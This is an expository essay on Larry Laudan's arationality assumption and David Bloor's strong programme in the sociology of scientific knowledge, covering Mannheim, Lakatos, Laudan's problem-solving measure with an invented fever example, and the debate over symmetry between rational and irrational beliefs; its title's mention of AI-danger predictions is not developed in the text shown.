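# Laudan's arationality assumption, Bloor's replies, and the explanation of right and wrong predictions of AI danger

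## The strong programme and the older division between philosophy and sociology

In 1977 the American philosopher of science Larry Laudan proposed the arationality assumption, the rule that sociologists should explain only those beliefs that rational considerations cannot account for. The rule is incompatible with the strong programme, which David Bloor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, had set out a year earlier. The strong programme is a plan for the sociology of knowledge in which the same types of cause explain true and false, rational and irrational beliefs. Laudan and Bloor debated the two positions in print in the early 1980s, and philosophers and sociologists have returned to the question since.

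Both men drew their cases from the history of science, but the question arises wherever people disagree and events later prove some of them right, as with predictions about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). People may be inclined to attribute a successful forecast to good judgement and a failed one to bias or interest.

### Four questions about a belief

Much of the dispute depends on distinguishing four things that people ordinarily conflate: whether a belief is true, whether it is rational, what reasons the believer had for it, and what caused it.

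Suppose that on Saturday morning Ruth believes the afternoon will be dry, because she has read a forecast that puts the chance of rain at 5 per cent. That afternoon it pours. Her brother Tom had expected rain, because Saturday is his birthday and it rained on his last two birthdays.

The weather alone made Ruth's belief false and Tom's true. Ruth's belief was still rational, because she relied on good evidence, and Tom's was not. The downpour doesn't change either judgment, because neither of them could have known about it in the morning. A reason here is whatever the believer took to count in favour of the belief, so both had one, though Tom's, the birthdays, was poor.

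Causes are harder to establish. If reading the forecast made Ruth expect a dry afternoon, her reason was also a cause. But perhaps she wanted her lunch so badly that she would have expected sunshine whatever the forecast. In that case she had a good reason, but it did not cause her belief. To find out, we would have to know what she would have believed if the forecast had been bad. And if the forecast did cause her belief, it did so partly because her schooling taught her to trust meteorologists, her neighbours trust them too, and a public institution trains and pays them.

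An explanation that cites the forecast is a rational explanation, because it gives Ruth's reasons and evidence. An explanation that cites her schooling, her neighbours or the standing of the weather service is a social explanation. Both could be correct in her case. Laudan and Bloor differ mainly on whether the two kinds compete, so that a successful rational explanation leaves the sociologist nothing to explain. They agree on more than their polemics suggest. Bloor and his colleague Barry Barnes accept that good reasons can cause beliefs, as Freedman (2005) points out in *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain*.

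Laudan's rule divides beliefs by whether they are rational, not by whether they are true. It therefore puts Ruth among the people who reasoned well, even though she was wrong, and Tom, who was right, among those who did not.

### The older division of labour

Before the 1970s, few people would have seen a conflict between the philosophy and the sociology of science. According to Lõhkivi (2002), these two fields and the sociology of knowledge were then unconnected disciplines. Philosophers asked what made a theory acceptable, while sociologists of science studied the scientific community. In 1942, for example, the American sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that he took to govern it. Iseda, in *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, lists them as universalism, communal ownership of results, disinterestedness and organised scepticism. Such an inquiry can explain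 why a community produces reliable results in general, without explaining why its members accept a particular theory of heat or heredity.

The sociology of knowledge dealt with the content of beliefs, but its founders did not apply it to natural science. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim traced the basic categories of traditional societies, such as space, time, class and cause, to the way those societies organised themselves, but he did not extend this treatment to modern science. The philosopher Mary Hesse gives two reasons for this in her chapter of *Scientific Knowledge Socialized* (Hronszky, Feher and Dajka, 1988). Durkheim's view of human history rested on a scientific theory of evolution, which he could not treat as a social product without apparently undermining his own position. He also regarded scientific method as the highest form that knowledge had reached.

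Karl Mannheim, the Hungarian-born sociologist, turned this reticence into a principle. In *Ideology and Utopia*, whose English edition appeared in 1936, he held that social causes are a demonstrated fact only where an investigator can show that thought did not develop "in accordance with immanent laws", meaning principles internal to thinking, such as logic or the demands of the subject matter. The investigator therefore first asks whether a line of thought could have developed by its own logic, and turns to social causes where it did not. On this view, a mathematician's acceptance of the conclusion of a valid proof needs no sociological explanation, but a sociologist may explain why landowners and factory workers read the same economic facts in opposite ways, because logic alone does not account for the difference.

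Imre Lakatos, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, reached a similar result from within the philosophy of science. His unit of study was the research programme, a series of theories that share a "hard core" of ideas. Scientists leave the core alone and modify the assumptions around it according to a plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* gives the example of Newton, who first treated the sun and the earth as points with mass, an assumption that later versions of the theory could replace with more realistic ones. Such a plan can explain why scientists keep working on a programme for years despite awkward observations.

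Lakatos divided the history of science into internal and external history. On his account, the historian chooses a philosophy of science, derives rules for good scientific conduct from it, and compares them with what scientists did. Conduct that fits the rules belongs to internal history, and the rules explain it. The historian looks for psychological and social causes only where conduct departs from the rules, and such conduct belongs to external history.

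Under this procedure, what sociologists are left to explain depends on what philosophers count as rational. A strict falsificationist holds that scientists should reject theories that make false predictions. If an astronomer keeps a theory after one of its predictions has failed, the falsificationist has to count this as irrational and assign it to external history. Lakatos allowed scientists to keep a theory as long as their research programme continued to predict new facts, so for him the same conduct could belong to internal history. The classification doesn't depend on whether the theory is true either, so a scientist who followed the rules to a theory that later generations abandoned remains in internal history.

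That last feature is easy to miss because Bloor described the older approach as a "sociology of error". The course slides *The 'strong programme' and scientific anti-realism* summarise his complaint that historians gave internal explanations for the beliefs they deemed true and external ones for those they deemed false. The complaint fits a historian who sorts beliefs by truth, but it fits Lakatos less well, since he sorted them by whether scientists had kept to the rules. Bloor's objections to Mannheim and Lakatos themselves do not depend on this label.

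### Bloor's four tenets

The strong programme came out of the Science Studies Unit at Edinburgh, which the university had set up in the 1960s to teach scientists about science and society. Bloor was its first appointment. He had taken a degree in mathematics and philosophy and had then studied experimental psychology at Cambridge. His colleagues were Barnes, a former research chemist, and the historian Steven Shapin, who had done research in genetics. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976) Bloor laid down four requirements for a sociology of scientific knowledge:

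1. It would be causal, or "concerned with the conditions which bring about belief or states of knowledge". Bloor adds that "other types of causes apart from social ones" will cooperate in producing belief.
2. It would be impartial between true and false beliefs, between rational and irrational ones, and between successes and failures. The sociologist has to explain both members of each pair.
3. Its explanations would be symmetrical: "The same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs."
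4. The programme would also be reflexive: sociologists must in principle be able to explain their own beliefs in the same way. If they could not, Bloor argues, the existence of sociology would refute what sociologists hold about knowledge.

A historian who explains every belief, the true ones by evidence and the false ones by class interest, is impartial in Bloor's sense but still breaks the symmetry principle. In stating the symmetry principle, Bloor names only true and false beliefs, with a "say" that marks them as an example, whereas under impartiality he lists three pairs. Much of the later argument is about whether what holds for truth and falsity also holds for rationality and irrationality.

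Two beliefs can have "the same types of cause" without having identical causes. Kusch illustrates this in *Scientific Realism and Social Epistemology* with an example from the philosopher Tim Lewens. Two people with equally good eyesight each look into a room. One room is an ordinary cube. The other is an Ames room, a trapezoid that looks like a cube from the right spot. The first person forms a true belief about the room's shape and the second a false one, but the account of what happens in their eyes and brains is the same. The causes are still not identical, because the rooms differ and a full explanation would have to mention that.

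Kusch uses Shapin's 1979 study of phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh as a case from the history of science. Phrenologists held that the mind consists of some 27 to 35 inborn faculties, each with its own organ in the brain, and that the shape of the skull reveals how strong each faculty is. The theory's advocates came from the city's rising middle class, and Shapin argued that it suited their social position. Traditional accounts listed six faculties, and phrenology's longer list made a growing variety of trades and professions look natural. The theory also made the brain the organ of the mind, which weakened an old contrast between a governing "spirit" and labouring "hands".

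Shapin treated these interests as only part of the cause. The phrenologists also examined brains in detail and were the first to recognise that grey and white matter have distinct functions, so their observations belong in the explanation alongside their social position. Shapin explained the parts of phrenology that later scientists accepted and the parts they rejected in the same way, without trying to separate them. The study shows how a causal explanation can combine evidence and interest. It is harder to tell from the match between a theory and its supporters' interests how much the evidence and the interests each contributed, or how many of these people would have believed in phrenology without the social advantage.

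In Briatte's *Interview with David Bloor* (2007), Bloor rejected as "completely indefensible" critics' frequent reading of the strong programme as a denial that evidence matters. He recommended equal curiosity about true and false beliefs, and distinguished this from the thesis that all beliefs are equally valid, which he does not hold. He observed that the symmetry principle presupposes that some beliefs are true and others false. In the same interview, he traced the programme's causal outlook to the scientific training that he, Barnes and Shapin shared, and thought that a group with a background in the humanities might have produced something quite different. This is the kind of social explanation of the strong programme that its own reflexivity tenet calls for.

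The word "social" causes trouble because it has two uses, which Iseda separates. In one, a social factor is something outside the evidence, such as class, nationality or a professional stake in the outcome. In the other, science is social because scientists work as a community with its own norms and ways of reaching decisions. A belief can be both thoroughly social in this wider sense and thoroughly rational. Hesse makes a related point with an imaginary anthropologist living among the physicists of the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. To understand them, the anthropologist has to learn what they count as a test, a sound argument or an established result. The sociologist therefore keeps the physicists' reasons in the account and also asks how their community came to have those standards.

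### Laudan, Bloor and the texts of the dispute

Laudan (1941–2022) studied physics before taking a doctorate in philosophy at Princeton, and taught for many years at the University of Pittsburgh. He defended science as rational and progressive, but rejected the view that its success proves its theories true. One of his best-known arguments is that the history of science is full of successful theories that scientists later rejected. A philosopher who believes this has a strong motive for separating rationality from truth, because if only true beliefs could be given rational explanations, much of the best science of the past would be left for sociologists to explain.

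The main texts appeared in this order:

- 1976: Bloor, *Knowledge and Social Imagery*, with the four tenets.
- 1977: Laudan, *Progress and Its Problems*, with the arationality assumption.
- 1979: Barnes, "Vicissitudes of Belief", a review of Laudan's book in the journal *Social Studies of Science*.
- 1981: Laudan, "The Pseudo-Science of Science?", and Bloor's reply, "The Strengths of the Strong Programme". PhilArchive lists them on consecutive pages of *Philosophy of the Social Sciences*.
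- 1982: Laudan, "More on Bloor", a four-page rejoinder in the same journal.
- 1984: *Scientific Rationality: The Sociological Turn*, in which the philosopher James Robert Brown reprinted the two papers of 1981.
- 1988: Bloor, "Rationalism, Supernaturalism, and the Sociology of Knowledge", his chapter in the volume by Hronszky and colleagues.
- 1996: Laudan, *Beyond Positivism and Relativism*, which, as Feher (1996) notes, contains his criticism of the strong programme again as its tenth chapter.
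- 2004: Laudan, "The Epistemic, the Cognitive, and the Social", an essay on the aims of science other than truth.

Some of these dates are misleading. The arguments cited from the 1984 volume date from 1981. Bloor's 1988 chapter comes from a conference at Veszprém, Hungary, in August 1984, so it belongs with the earlier papers. It is only a partial reply to Laudan, because Bloor quotes him as the clearest spokesman for the rationalist position but declines to discuss his theory in detail and refers the reader to Barnes's review. Bloor published the impartiality tenet a year before Laudan published the arationality assumption, although Freedman describes the tenet as essentially a response to Lakatos and Laudan.

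## What the arationality assumption says

Laudan's assumption, stated on page 202 of *Progress and Its Problems*, is that the sociology of knowledge may be used to explain a belief if and only if the belief's rational merits cannot explain it. The "if" means that sociologists may look for social causes when a belief's merits do not explain why someone holds it, and the "only if" means that they may not do so when the merits do explain it.

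Bloor does not dispute the permission, since the strong programme covers irrational beliefs too. He disputes the ban, which is often the only part commentators mention. Mamchur, in *Принцип «арациональности» и его границы* ("The principle of 'arationality' and its limits"), translates Laudan's condition into Russian as "only when", which drops the permission. The philosopher W. H. Newton-Smith, in *The Rationality of Science* (1981), sums up the rule as "sociology is only for deviants".

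The assumption permits a sociologist to investigate a belief held without good reasons, but the belief's causes may lie in one person's psychology. Newton-Smith observes that people can hold such beliefs because they were careless, not very clever, or acting on a hunch, and none of these has much to do with class or institutions.

Laudan makes a parallel claim about what scientists do. When a thinker acts rationally, "we need inquire no further into the causes of his action". An irrational act needs further explanation, "even if he believes it to be rational". Someone other than the thinker therefore has to judge whether his reasons were good.

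### Why true beliefs can fall to sociology

The word "merits" in the rule refers to the reasons and evidence for a belief at the time, not to its truth. Laudan drew this consequence himself in *The Philosophy of Progress* (1981), a reply to critics of his book. He argued that the evidence in the sixteenth century did not yet justify accepting Copernicus's theory that the earth moves around the sun. It was more rational to accept Ptolemy's system, with the earth at the centre, or Tycho Brahe's, in which the sun circles the earth and the other planets circle the sun. An astronomer who accepted either system for good reasons was wrong, but under the rule the sociologist has nothing to explain. The early Copernicans were much nearer the truth, and a sociologist may ask why they accepted the new theory.

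The historian Robert Westman had offered an explanation of this kind when he suggested that Rheticus, an early follower of Copernicus, had wanted a father figure. Laudan replied that this might be correct, but that Rheticus would then have been irrational, because he had accepted an astronomical theory for a reason that had nothing to do with astronomy. Laudan also thought it was irrational to accept Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1930s, even though geologists now have good grounds to accept a rather similar theory.

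Popular examples can hide the fact that the rule depends on rational support rather than truth. Mamchur illustrates the rule with Darwinism, which would need no sociological explanation, and Lysenkoism, the Soviet doctrine that rejected genetics, which would need one. Darwinism is true and well supported and Lysenkoism is neither, so a rule based on truth would sort them the same way.

Laudan also distinguishes accepting a theory from pursuing it. People accept a theory when they treat it as the best account available, and pursue it when they work on it to see how much it can explain. Laudan thought it was rational for the early Copernicans to pursue Copernicus's theory but irrational for them to accept it. A historian who applies the arationality assumption therefore has to know whether a person accepted a theory or only pursued it.

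### Problem-solving effectiveness

Applying the rule requires a test of rational merit, and Laudan provided one in the same book. He regards science as problem-solving. Truth plays no part in the test, because he thinks scientists could not recognise a true theory if they had one, or even tell whether they were getting closer to it.

The philosopher of science Noretta Koertge sets out the details of Laudan's account, before attacking them, in *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* (1981). On this account, someone has an empirical problem when they think that something is the case and that it deserves an explanation, even if they are wrong about the fact. Mellor (1981), in *Some Problems about Solving Problems*, gives the example of the medieval scholar Oresme, who had an empirical problem because he believed, falsely, that hot goat's blood splits diamonds. A theory solves such a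 problem if the theory and the particular circumstances together imply a description of the supposed fact.

Two kinds of failure count against a theory. An anomaly is an empirical problem that the theory fails to solve and a rival solves. A conceptual problem is a fault in the theory's ideas: they may be vague, circular or contradictory, or they may conflict with another doctrine that people have good grounds to hold. Laudan's measure of problem-solving effectiveness combines these, with each problem weighted by its importance:

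effectiveness = empirical problems solved − anomalies − conceptual problems

Scientists usually have to judge something larger than a single theory, which Laudan calls a research tradition. This is a long-lived framework within which they produce one theory after another, and it guides them in choosing, ranking and attacking problems. It plays much the same role in his account as the research programme does in Lakatos's. A tradition's adequacy depends on how effective its theories are, and its rate of progress depends on how their effectiveness changes over time. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, reports that Laudan considers it rational to pursue a tradition if it progresses faster than all its rivals.

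An invented case shows how the measure and the rule work together. A fever strikes a port town every summer. Physicians in one tradition blame the air from a nearby marsh, and physicians in another blame the wells. The air theory solves twelve empirical problems about the fever and the water theory solves nine, including seven that both solve. Every problem has a weight of one.

| | Air | Water |
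|---|---|---|
| Empirical problems solved | 12 | 9 |
| Anomalies | 2 | 5 |
| Conceptual problems | 1 | 3 |
| Effectiveness now | 9 | 1 |
| Effectiveness ten years ago | 9 | −4 |

The air theory is well ahead, but over the past ten years it has gained no points, while the water theory has gained five. Suppose also that the wells really are to blame, as investigators will establish a century later. Laudan's rule then sorts the physicians' choices as follows, provided those who chose rationally did so because of these merits.

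| Choice | Verdict on these counts | May a sociologist explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the air theory | Rational | No |
| Accepting the water theory | Irrational | Yes |
| Working on the water theory without accepting it | Rational | No |
| Devoting one's research to the air theory | Irrational, because the tradition has stopped progressing | Yes |

Under the arationality assumption, the sociologist may explain why some physicians accepted the water theory of the fever, which was right, but not why others accepted the air theory, which was mistaken.

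These verdicts depend heavily on the weights. Suppose one of the air theory's anomalies is the good health of some families who live beside the marsh but drink from a clean spring. If this problem deserves a weight of five, the air theory loses four points, the water theory gains four, and they tie at five each. At a weight of six, the water theory leads by six to four, and accepting it becomes rational.

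Laudan leaves ties between theories to the sociologist as well. A physician who picks one of two equally good theories does nothing irrational, but the theories' merits cannot explain the choice. This is presumably why Laudan called it the arationality assumption, not the irrationality assumption. He also leaves to sociology any case in which a scientist gives a problem more or less weight than it deserves, as when a physician ignores the families at the spring because he owns the wells.

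Newton-Smith objects that nobody can count the problems, because Laudan provides no way of telling where one ends and the next begins. If six families drink from the spring, a historian could count six problems instead of one, which has the same effect as giving a single problem a weight of six. Newton-Smith adds that a theory that describes a physical system at every instant solves infinitely many problems, one for each instant. In his 1981 reply, Laudan avoids the infinity by giving a theory credit only for states of affairs that someone has already observed. The total is then finite, but the historian still doesn't know whether to count one problem or six. Laudan concedes in the same paper that his theory still needs clear criteria for separating and weighting problems. Without them, the rule gives a definite answer only where one tradition leads on any sensible count.

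Conceptual problems raise another difficulty, because a theory may conflict with a religious or political doctrine. Koertge infers that, on Laudan's account, it was to some extent rational to discredit Galileo, Darwin and Mendel for contradicting well-entrenched ideologies. Laudan answers that such doctrines count only to the extent that they are empirically well founded, though he thinks theology, social theory and political philosophy have each met that condition at some time. A theologian's objection could therefore count as a rational reason against a scientific theory. If so, the rule would bar sociologists from explaining some beliefs that rest on religion or politics.

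### The case for the ban

Laudan's argument has three steps:

1. When a belief has both a rational and a social explanation, the rational one takes precedence.
2. A sufficient rational explanation needs no supplement.
3. Sociologists of knowledge therefore have to know which beliefs have a sufficient rational explanation before they begin, and for this they need a theory of rationality.

In his reply to Westman, Laudan says that good reasons support the preference in step 1, but he does not give them there. Everyday practice offers some support for the preference. Newton-Smith imagines a successful philosophy student who switches to Chinese. The student wants an academic career above all and believes that there will be jobs in Chinese studies but none in philosophy. Most people who hear this will not ask for further explanation.

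Newton-Smith thinks sociologists are right to find this habit puzzling, because rational conduct does not explain itself. He explains it by everyone's standing interest in following reason, since people who never adjusted their beliefs to experience would not survive long. This interest is so familiar that nobody mentions it, but when someone reasons badly, people want to know which other interest interfered. On his view, rational and irrational beliefs both have causes, and they differ in which causes are worth mentioning.

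"Sufficient" in step 2 can mean that an explanation is enough for its audience or that it lists every cause. Newton-Smith gives the example of an insurance inspector who reports that a short circuit caused a fire and doesn't mention oxygen, because people leave out whatever their listeners take for granted. The report is sufficient for the insurance company, but it doesn't list every cause. A physician's reasons for accepting the air theory may be sufficient in the same way. They explain to a historian why the physician preferred it to the water theory, but they leave out the medical school that taught the physician what to count as evidence.

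Step 2 is plausible if it means that sociologists should not replace a good rational explanation with a social one, but it does not follow that they cannot add to the rational explanation. Newton-Smith himself concludes that sociologists can ask how scientists came to have their aims, whether or not those aims were scientifically respectable. McMullin (1981) also looked for a position between the two camps, and criticised both the presumption of rationality he found in Lakatos and Laudan and the unrestricted sociology of the Edinburgh group.

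Under step 3, the philosopher's account of rationality largely determines what the sociologist can explain. Laudan complains that narrow accounts, such as those of Karl Popper and Rudolf Carnap, make the whole history of science seem irrational. A sociologist who relied on them would have almost everything to explain. Laudan designed his own account to count many more decisions as rational, which leaves the sociologist fewer to explain.

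But a philosopher's verdict that a choice was rational doesn't by itself explain the choice. Newton-Smith argues against Lakatos that even if past scientists made what we regard as the right choice, we still have to find out what they wanted and believed to know why they made it. The objection applies less to Laudan, because he presents his model as a description of the factors that have in fact influenced scientists. But presenting it this way makes step 3 harder to defend. To find out whether the merits of the air theory influenced a particular physician, a historian has to consider what else might have influenced him, including his social position. So some inquiry into social causes has to come before the conclusion that sociology has nothing to explain.

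### Standards of rationality that change

Laudan also holds that the methods of science change over time, which is a problem for the ban. Koertge, who at first doubted that basic standards had changed, gives an example from astronomy. Ptolemy thought a theory adequate if it matched any one of a cluster of observations. Tycho and Kepler developed a rudimentary way of allowing for measurement error, so a theory could pass Ptolemy's test and fail Kepler's.

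Feher argues that such changes undermine Laudan's position. If reasons that look good in one century look bad in the next, a belief can go from rational to irrational, or the other way. Galileo rejected Kepler's idea that the moon's attraction causes the tides because he thought it irrational, but today Galileo's own theory of the tides appears to rest on bad reasons. Laudan requires different types of explanation for rational and irrational beliefs, so the right type of explanation would have to change whenever a belief's status changed. Feher concludes that sooner or later both kinds of belief would receive both kinds of explanation, much as Bloor wanted.

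Laudan can avoid this result by judging a belief by the evidence and arguments of its own time, and rival theories by the best methods then available, as he does in his 1981 reply. An astronomer who matched Ptolemy's standard when there was no better one reasoned well, whatever Kepler did later. Newton-Smith recommends that historians do the same, using a separate model of good method for each period.

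Deciding which period's standards apply leaves open where those standards come from. Laudan asks what social factors shape the way rationality evolves. In a passage that Feher quotes, he imagines a "sociology of the rational" that would explain why certain cultures count certain things as good reasons. Suppose such a study found that astronomers began to allow for measurement errors partly because of how their observatories trained assistants. The full explanation of a rational belief that relied on this new standard would then include an indirect social cause.

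Laudan could reply that scientists change their methods for good reasons too. He denies that people may rationally adopt any method they like, and says they can find out which methods have the better arguments in a given context. If good reasons explained every change of method, sociologists of the rational would have nothing to explain. If they don't explain every change, the arationality assumption rules out a sociological explanation only of the step from a person's standards and evidence to the belief, and sociologists may still explain how the person came to have those standards.

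### What Laudan leaves to sociologists

The assumption concerns beliefs, so sociologists can still study scientific societies, laboratories and careers. Among beliefs, the cases Laudan leaves open to sociological explanation include accepting a worse research tradition, pursuing a theory that makes no progress, giving problems the wrong weight, and choosing between equally good alternatives. He thought the weighting of problems was especially open to "class, nationality, finance and other social influences".

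How many beliefs the assumption lets sociologists explain depends on how rational people are. Newton-Smith writes that Lakatos and Laudan regard the sociologist's province as small and unappetising. But in 1981 Laudan denied that people are always or even usually rational, and said that attempts at rational explanation often fail. If he is right, sociologists could have a great many beliefs to explain.

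He nevertheless expected little from research on them. In a passage of the 1977 book that Mamchur quotes, he points out that both workers' sons and aristocrats' sons defended Newton's theory in the eighteenth century, and that both conservatives and radicals accepted Darwinism in the 1870s. Copernicus's supporters in the seventeenth century included a university teacher (Galileo), a soldier (Descartes) and a priest (Mersenne). This variety is evidence against explaining support for these theories by class, politics or profession, but not against explaining it by social causes the supporters shared, such as a common training. Mamchur similarly objects that all of Laudan's examples of social influence are group interests, so they don't bear on sociologists who use "social" in its wider sense.

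### The later revision

Laudan returned to the boundary in 2004, in *The Epistemic, the Cognitive, and the Social*. He distinguishes epistemic values, which concern whether a theory is true or probable, from the wider class of cognitive values, which also includes scope, generality and explanatory power. Scientists want a theory to explain a wide range of facts, and Laudan argues that this demand is reasonable, though it has nothing to do with truth.

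His proof starts with a theory *T* of wide scope and one of its narrow consequences, *c*. Since *c* must be true if *T* is, *c* is at least as probable as *T*: P(*c*) ≥ P(*T*). For example, Newton's law of gravitation implies that a particular apple will fall under particular conditions. The statement about the apple is at least as probable as the law, yet no scientist would prefer it as a theory. The law must therefore be better for some reason other than its probability.

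Laudan reads Mannheim as assigning to sociologists the beliefs that have no compelling epistemic rationale. He then proposes assigning them only the beliefs that have no cognitive rationale, though he calls his views on the subject "too complex, and too tentative" for a simple formula. His position has changed since 1977 less than the new terms make it seem. By his earlier standard of problem-solving effectiveness, a theory was already better if it explained more facts, whether or not it was true.

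The steady-state theory in cosmology shows how Laudan differs from Mannheim. It held that the universe has always looked much as it does now. According to Laudan, cosmologists rejected it in the 1960s, though no one had refuted it, because it did not explain the cosmic background radiation, a faint glow from all parts of the sky that researchers at Bell Labs had discovered. If failure to explain a fact is no evidence that a theory is false, the rejection had no epistemic rationale. A sociologist could then explain the rejection under Mannheim's criterion, as Laudan presents it, but not under Laudan's own, because the theory's lack of scope was a good cognitive reason to reject it.

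The example is open to challenge because Laudan's proof compares a theory with its own consequences, not with a rival. The rival big-bang theory gave cosmologists reason to expect the radiation. If the steady-state theory did not, the discovery made the big bang more probable by comparison, which gave cosmologists an epistemic reason for their choice. Mannheim's criterion would then also rule out a sociological explanation. Laudan's revision excludes more beliefs from sociology than Mannheim's criterion does only where scope is a merit but not evidence of truth.

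## Laudan's 1981 attack on the symmetry principle

If the symmetry principle is right, rational and irrational beliefs have the same types of cause, and Laudan has no grounds for barring sociologists from explaining the rational ones. He therefore attacked the principle directly in "The Pseudo-Science of Science?" (1981). The title alludes to Bloor's ambition to study science scientifically. Lõhkivi reports that Bloor points to the natural sciences, which he thinks have always followed his four tenets. Laudan objected that nearly everyone already accepts most of the tenets, and that there is no evidence for the symmetry principle, which is disputed.

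### What nearly everyone accepts

Bloor presented his demand for causal explanation as a break with philosophers who had exempted true and rational beliefs from it. Laudan found it hard to take seriously the idea that philosophers had ever done so. Many had denied that rational beliefs have social causes, but that amounts to denying that they have any causes only if "sociology has a monopoly on causes". If a chemist believes that a powder is copper sulphate because it turned water blue, the explanation that cites the blue water is causal but not social.

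Bloor replied that Laudan had misread him. Bloor had accused philosophers of treating true beliefs as self-explanatory, not as uncaused, and he quoted Laudan's own remark that we "need inquire no further" into the causes of a rational action. The remark supports Bloor here, because Laudan was telling historians to stop looking for causes once the reasons are clear, not denying that rational actions have causes. Both men think that beliefs have causes, but they disagree about when an explanation is complete.

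Laudan has little reason to quarrel with impartiality or reflexivity either. He wants both rational and irrational beliefs explained, though by different types of explanation, and anyone who thinks all beliefs have causes has to include the beliefs of sociologists. Symmetry is therefore the tenet that separates Bloor from his opponents.

### Evidence for a rule of method

Laudan complains that the tenets lack evidence. Lõhkivi answers that scientists seldom prove their methodological principles empirically, and that such principles need a theoretical justification instead. Newton, for example, told natural philosophers to assign the same causes, as far as possible, to effects of the same kind, such as the fall of stones in Europe and in America. No experiment had established this rule, but physicists kept it because the physics they built with it worked.

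The answer succeeds if the symmetry principle is only a rule about where sociologists should look. But Barnes and Bloor also present it as a claim about the world. In a joint 1982 paper, which the website Futurebased quotes, they postulate that all beliefs are on a par "with respect to the causes of their credibility". Research could show this to be false, so it is fair to ask for evidence. Laudan asked the same of himself, writing in his 1981 reply to his critics that his central question about his own theory was "Is science what I claim it to be?"

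The symmetry principle has had mixed results as a rule of method. Lõhkivi credits the strong programme with a way out of "Whig history", which judges past science by modern standards, and points out that the study of scientific controversies has become a field of its own. Iseda reports that in 1992 the sociologist Stephen Cole conceded that sociologists had shown social influences on scientists' everyday activity. But Cole argued that they had not connected these influences to the content of any particular result, such as E = mc², and that they had no convincing account of why some ideas win general acceptance and others do not. If Cole is right, the rule has led sociologists to ask good questions, but they have not yet shown that the same types of cause lie behind accepted and rejected ideas.

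Even so, "pseudo-science" is too strong a word for a claim that still lacks evidence. In "The Demise of the Demarcation Problem" (1983), Laudan himself urged philosophers to stop using the word and to ask only whether a claim has good evidence.

### Three symmetries

Laudan extended the symmetry principle to all three pairs of beliefs in Bloor's impartiality tenet. In a passage that Feher quotes, he breaks the principle into three claims:

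- Epistemic symmetry: the same types of cause explain true and false beliefs.
- Rational symmetry: the same types of cause explain rational and irrational beliefs.
- Pragmatic symmetry: the same types of cause explain successful and unsuccessful beliefs.

These claims are independent, because the three pairs divide beliefs in different ways. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, was false, but it was rational to accept for centuries and predicted the planets' positions fairly well. A philosopher can therefore accept one symmetry and reject another.

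Laudan has good reason to accept epistemic symmetry. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), he did not dispute that some theories are true, but added "we know not which". If nobody knows which theories are true, a historian cannot use a theory's truth to decide what type of explanation to give.

This reason applies to scientific theories, but not to simple claims that anyone can check, such as whether it rained on Saturday. For those, the reason to accept epistemic symmetry is that the truth of a belief does not reveal how someone arrived at it. Galileo was right that the moon has mountains, and wrong to suggest that comets might be an optical effect of sunlight on vapours. We cannot infer from this alone that he reached the correct view by careful observation and the incorrect one out of spite towards his rivals. He may have done so, but a historian would have to find that out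 from his letters, notebooks and instruments.

The moon's mountains helped cause Galileo's belief in them, since they cast the shadows he saw through his telescope. But the facts can differ while the types of cause stay the same, as with the ordinary room and the Ames room.

Laudan accepts epistemic symmetry and can still hold the arationality assumption, because that assumption does not distinguish between true and false beliefs. He therefore agrees with Bloor about true and false beliefs, the only pair named in Bloor's statement of the symmetry principle.

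Laudan's position on pragmatic symmetry is harder to infer from his theory, because it depends on when a belief succeeds and who knows about it. Suppose a navigator trusts a set of star tables because ships using them have returned safely for thirty years. On Laudan's measure, solving problems is what makes a theory rational to accept. An explanation of the navigator's trust would then include a type of cause that is missing when someone trusts useless tables out of family loyalty. Now suppose that another navigator adopts untried tables on a whim, and they turn out to be excellent. Their later success cannot have caused the choice, so it gives Laudan no reason to explain the choice differently from a whim that ended in shipwreck. Laudan thus has grounds to reject pragmatic symmetry where people knew of a belief's success and relied on it, but not where the success came afterwards.

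### The argument against rational symmetry

Laudan's main target is rational symmetry. His argument starts from what he calls a "not unfamiliar" account of rationality, on which a belief is rational if the believer can give reasons for it and can show that they came before the belief. Rational beliefs, on this account, result from "ratiocination and reflection", and other beliefs do not. Feher disputes the definition, as Bloor did before, but the argument is easier to assess with the definition in place. It runs as follows:

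1. A belief is rational if the believer reached it by reasoning from considerations that he or she already accepted.
2. A belief is irrational if the believer did not reach it in this way.
3. Reasoning is therefore among the causes of rational beliefs, and not among the causes of irrational ones.
4. A causal explanation of a belief has to cite what caused it.
5. Reasoning is a different type of cause from those that produce a belief without it.
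6. Explanations of rational and irrational beliefs therefore have to cite different types of cause, and rational symmetry is false.

Reasons count as causes in this argument, so Bloor cannot answer it by saying that philosophers ignore causes. Nola (2003) similarly argues in *The Edinburgh connection II* that advocates of the strong programme set up a false opposition between philosophers' rational models of belief and their own causal models.

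Even if every step is sound, Laudan's conclusion is weaker than the ban in the arationality assumption. The conclusion is that explanations of rational beliefs include one type of cause that explanations of irrational beliefs lack. The two kinds of explanation could still share other types of cause, including social ones. Laudan still needs his earlier premise that a sufficient rational explanation needs no supplement to derive the ban.

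### What counts as the same type of cause

Step 5 depends on how finely one sorts causes into types. Suppose that two geology students in the 1960s, Anna and Paul, come to believe that the continents move, both influenced by the same professor. The professor taught Anna to read magnetic surveys of the ocean floor. She worked through the surveys herself, and they convinced her. Paul never looked at the evidence. He wanted a place in the professor's research group and adopted the opinions he thought would get him one.

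The two explanations are alike when described broadly, since in both a teacher influenced a student who depended on him. They are different when described in more detail, because Anna's teacher influenced her by enabling her to assess evidence, and Paul's influenced him by giving him a motive to agree. Both descriptions are accurate, but Bloor's principle is true of the students only under the broad description, and the phrase "the same types of cause" does not specify which description to use.

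Freedman argues that Bloor and Barnes can keep their principle only by describing causes so broadly that the principle becomes almost empty. They never provide a classification of causes, and Freedman asks whether a commitment to a standard of evidence is the same type of cause as a grudge or a mind-altering drug. On this view, all such causes share only the property of being "fundamentally social".

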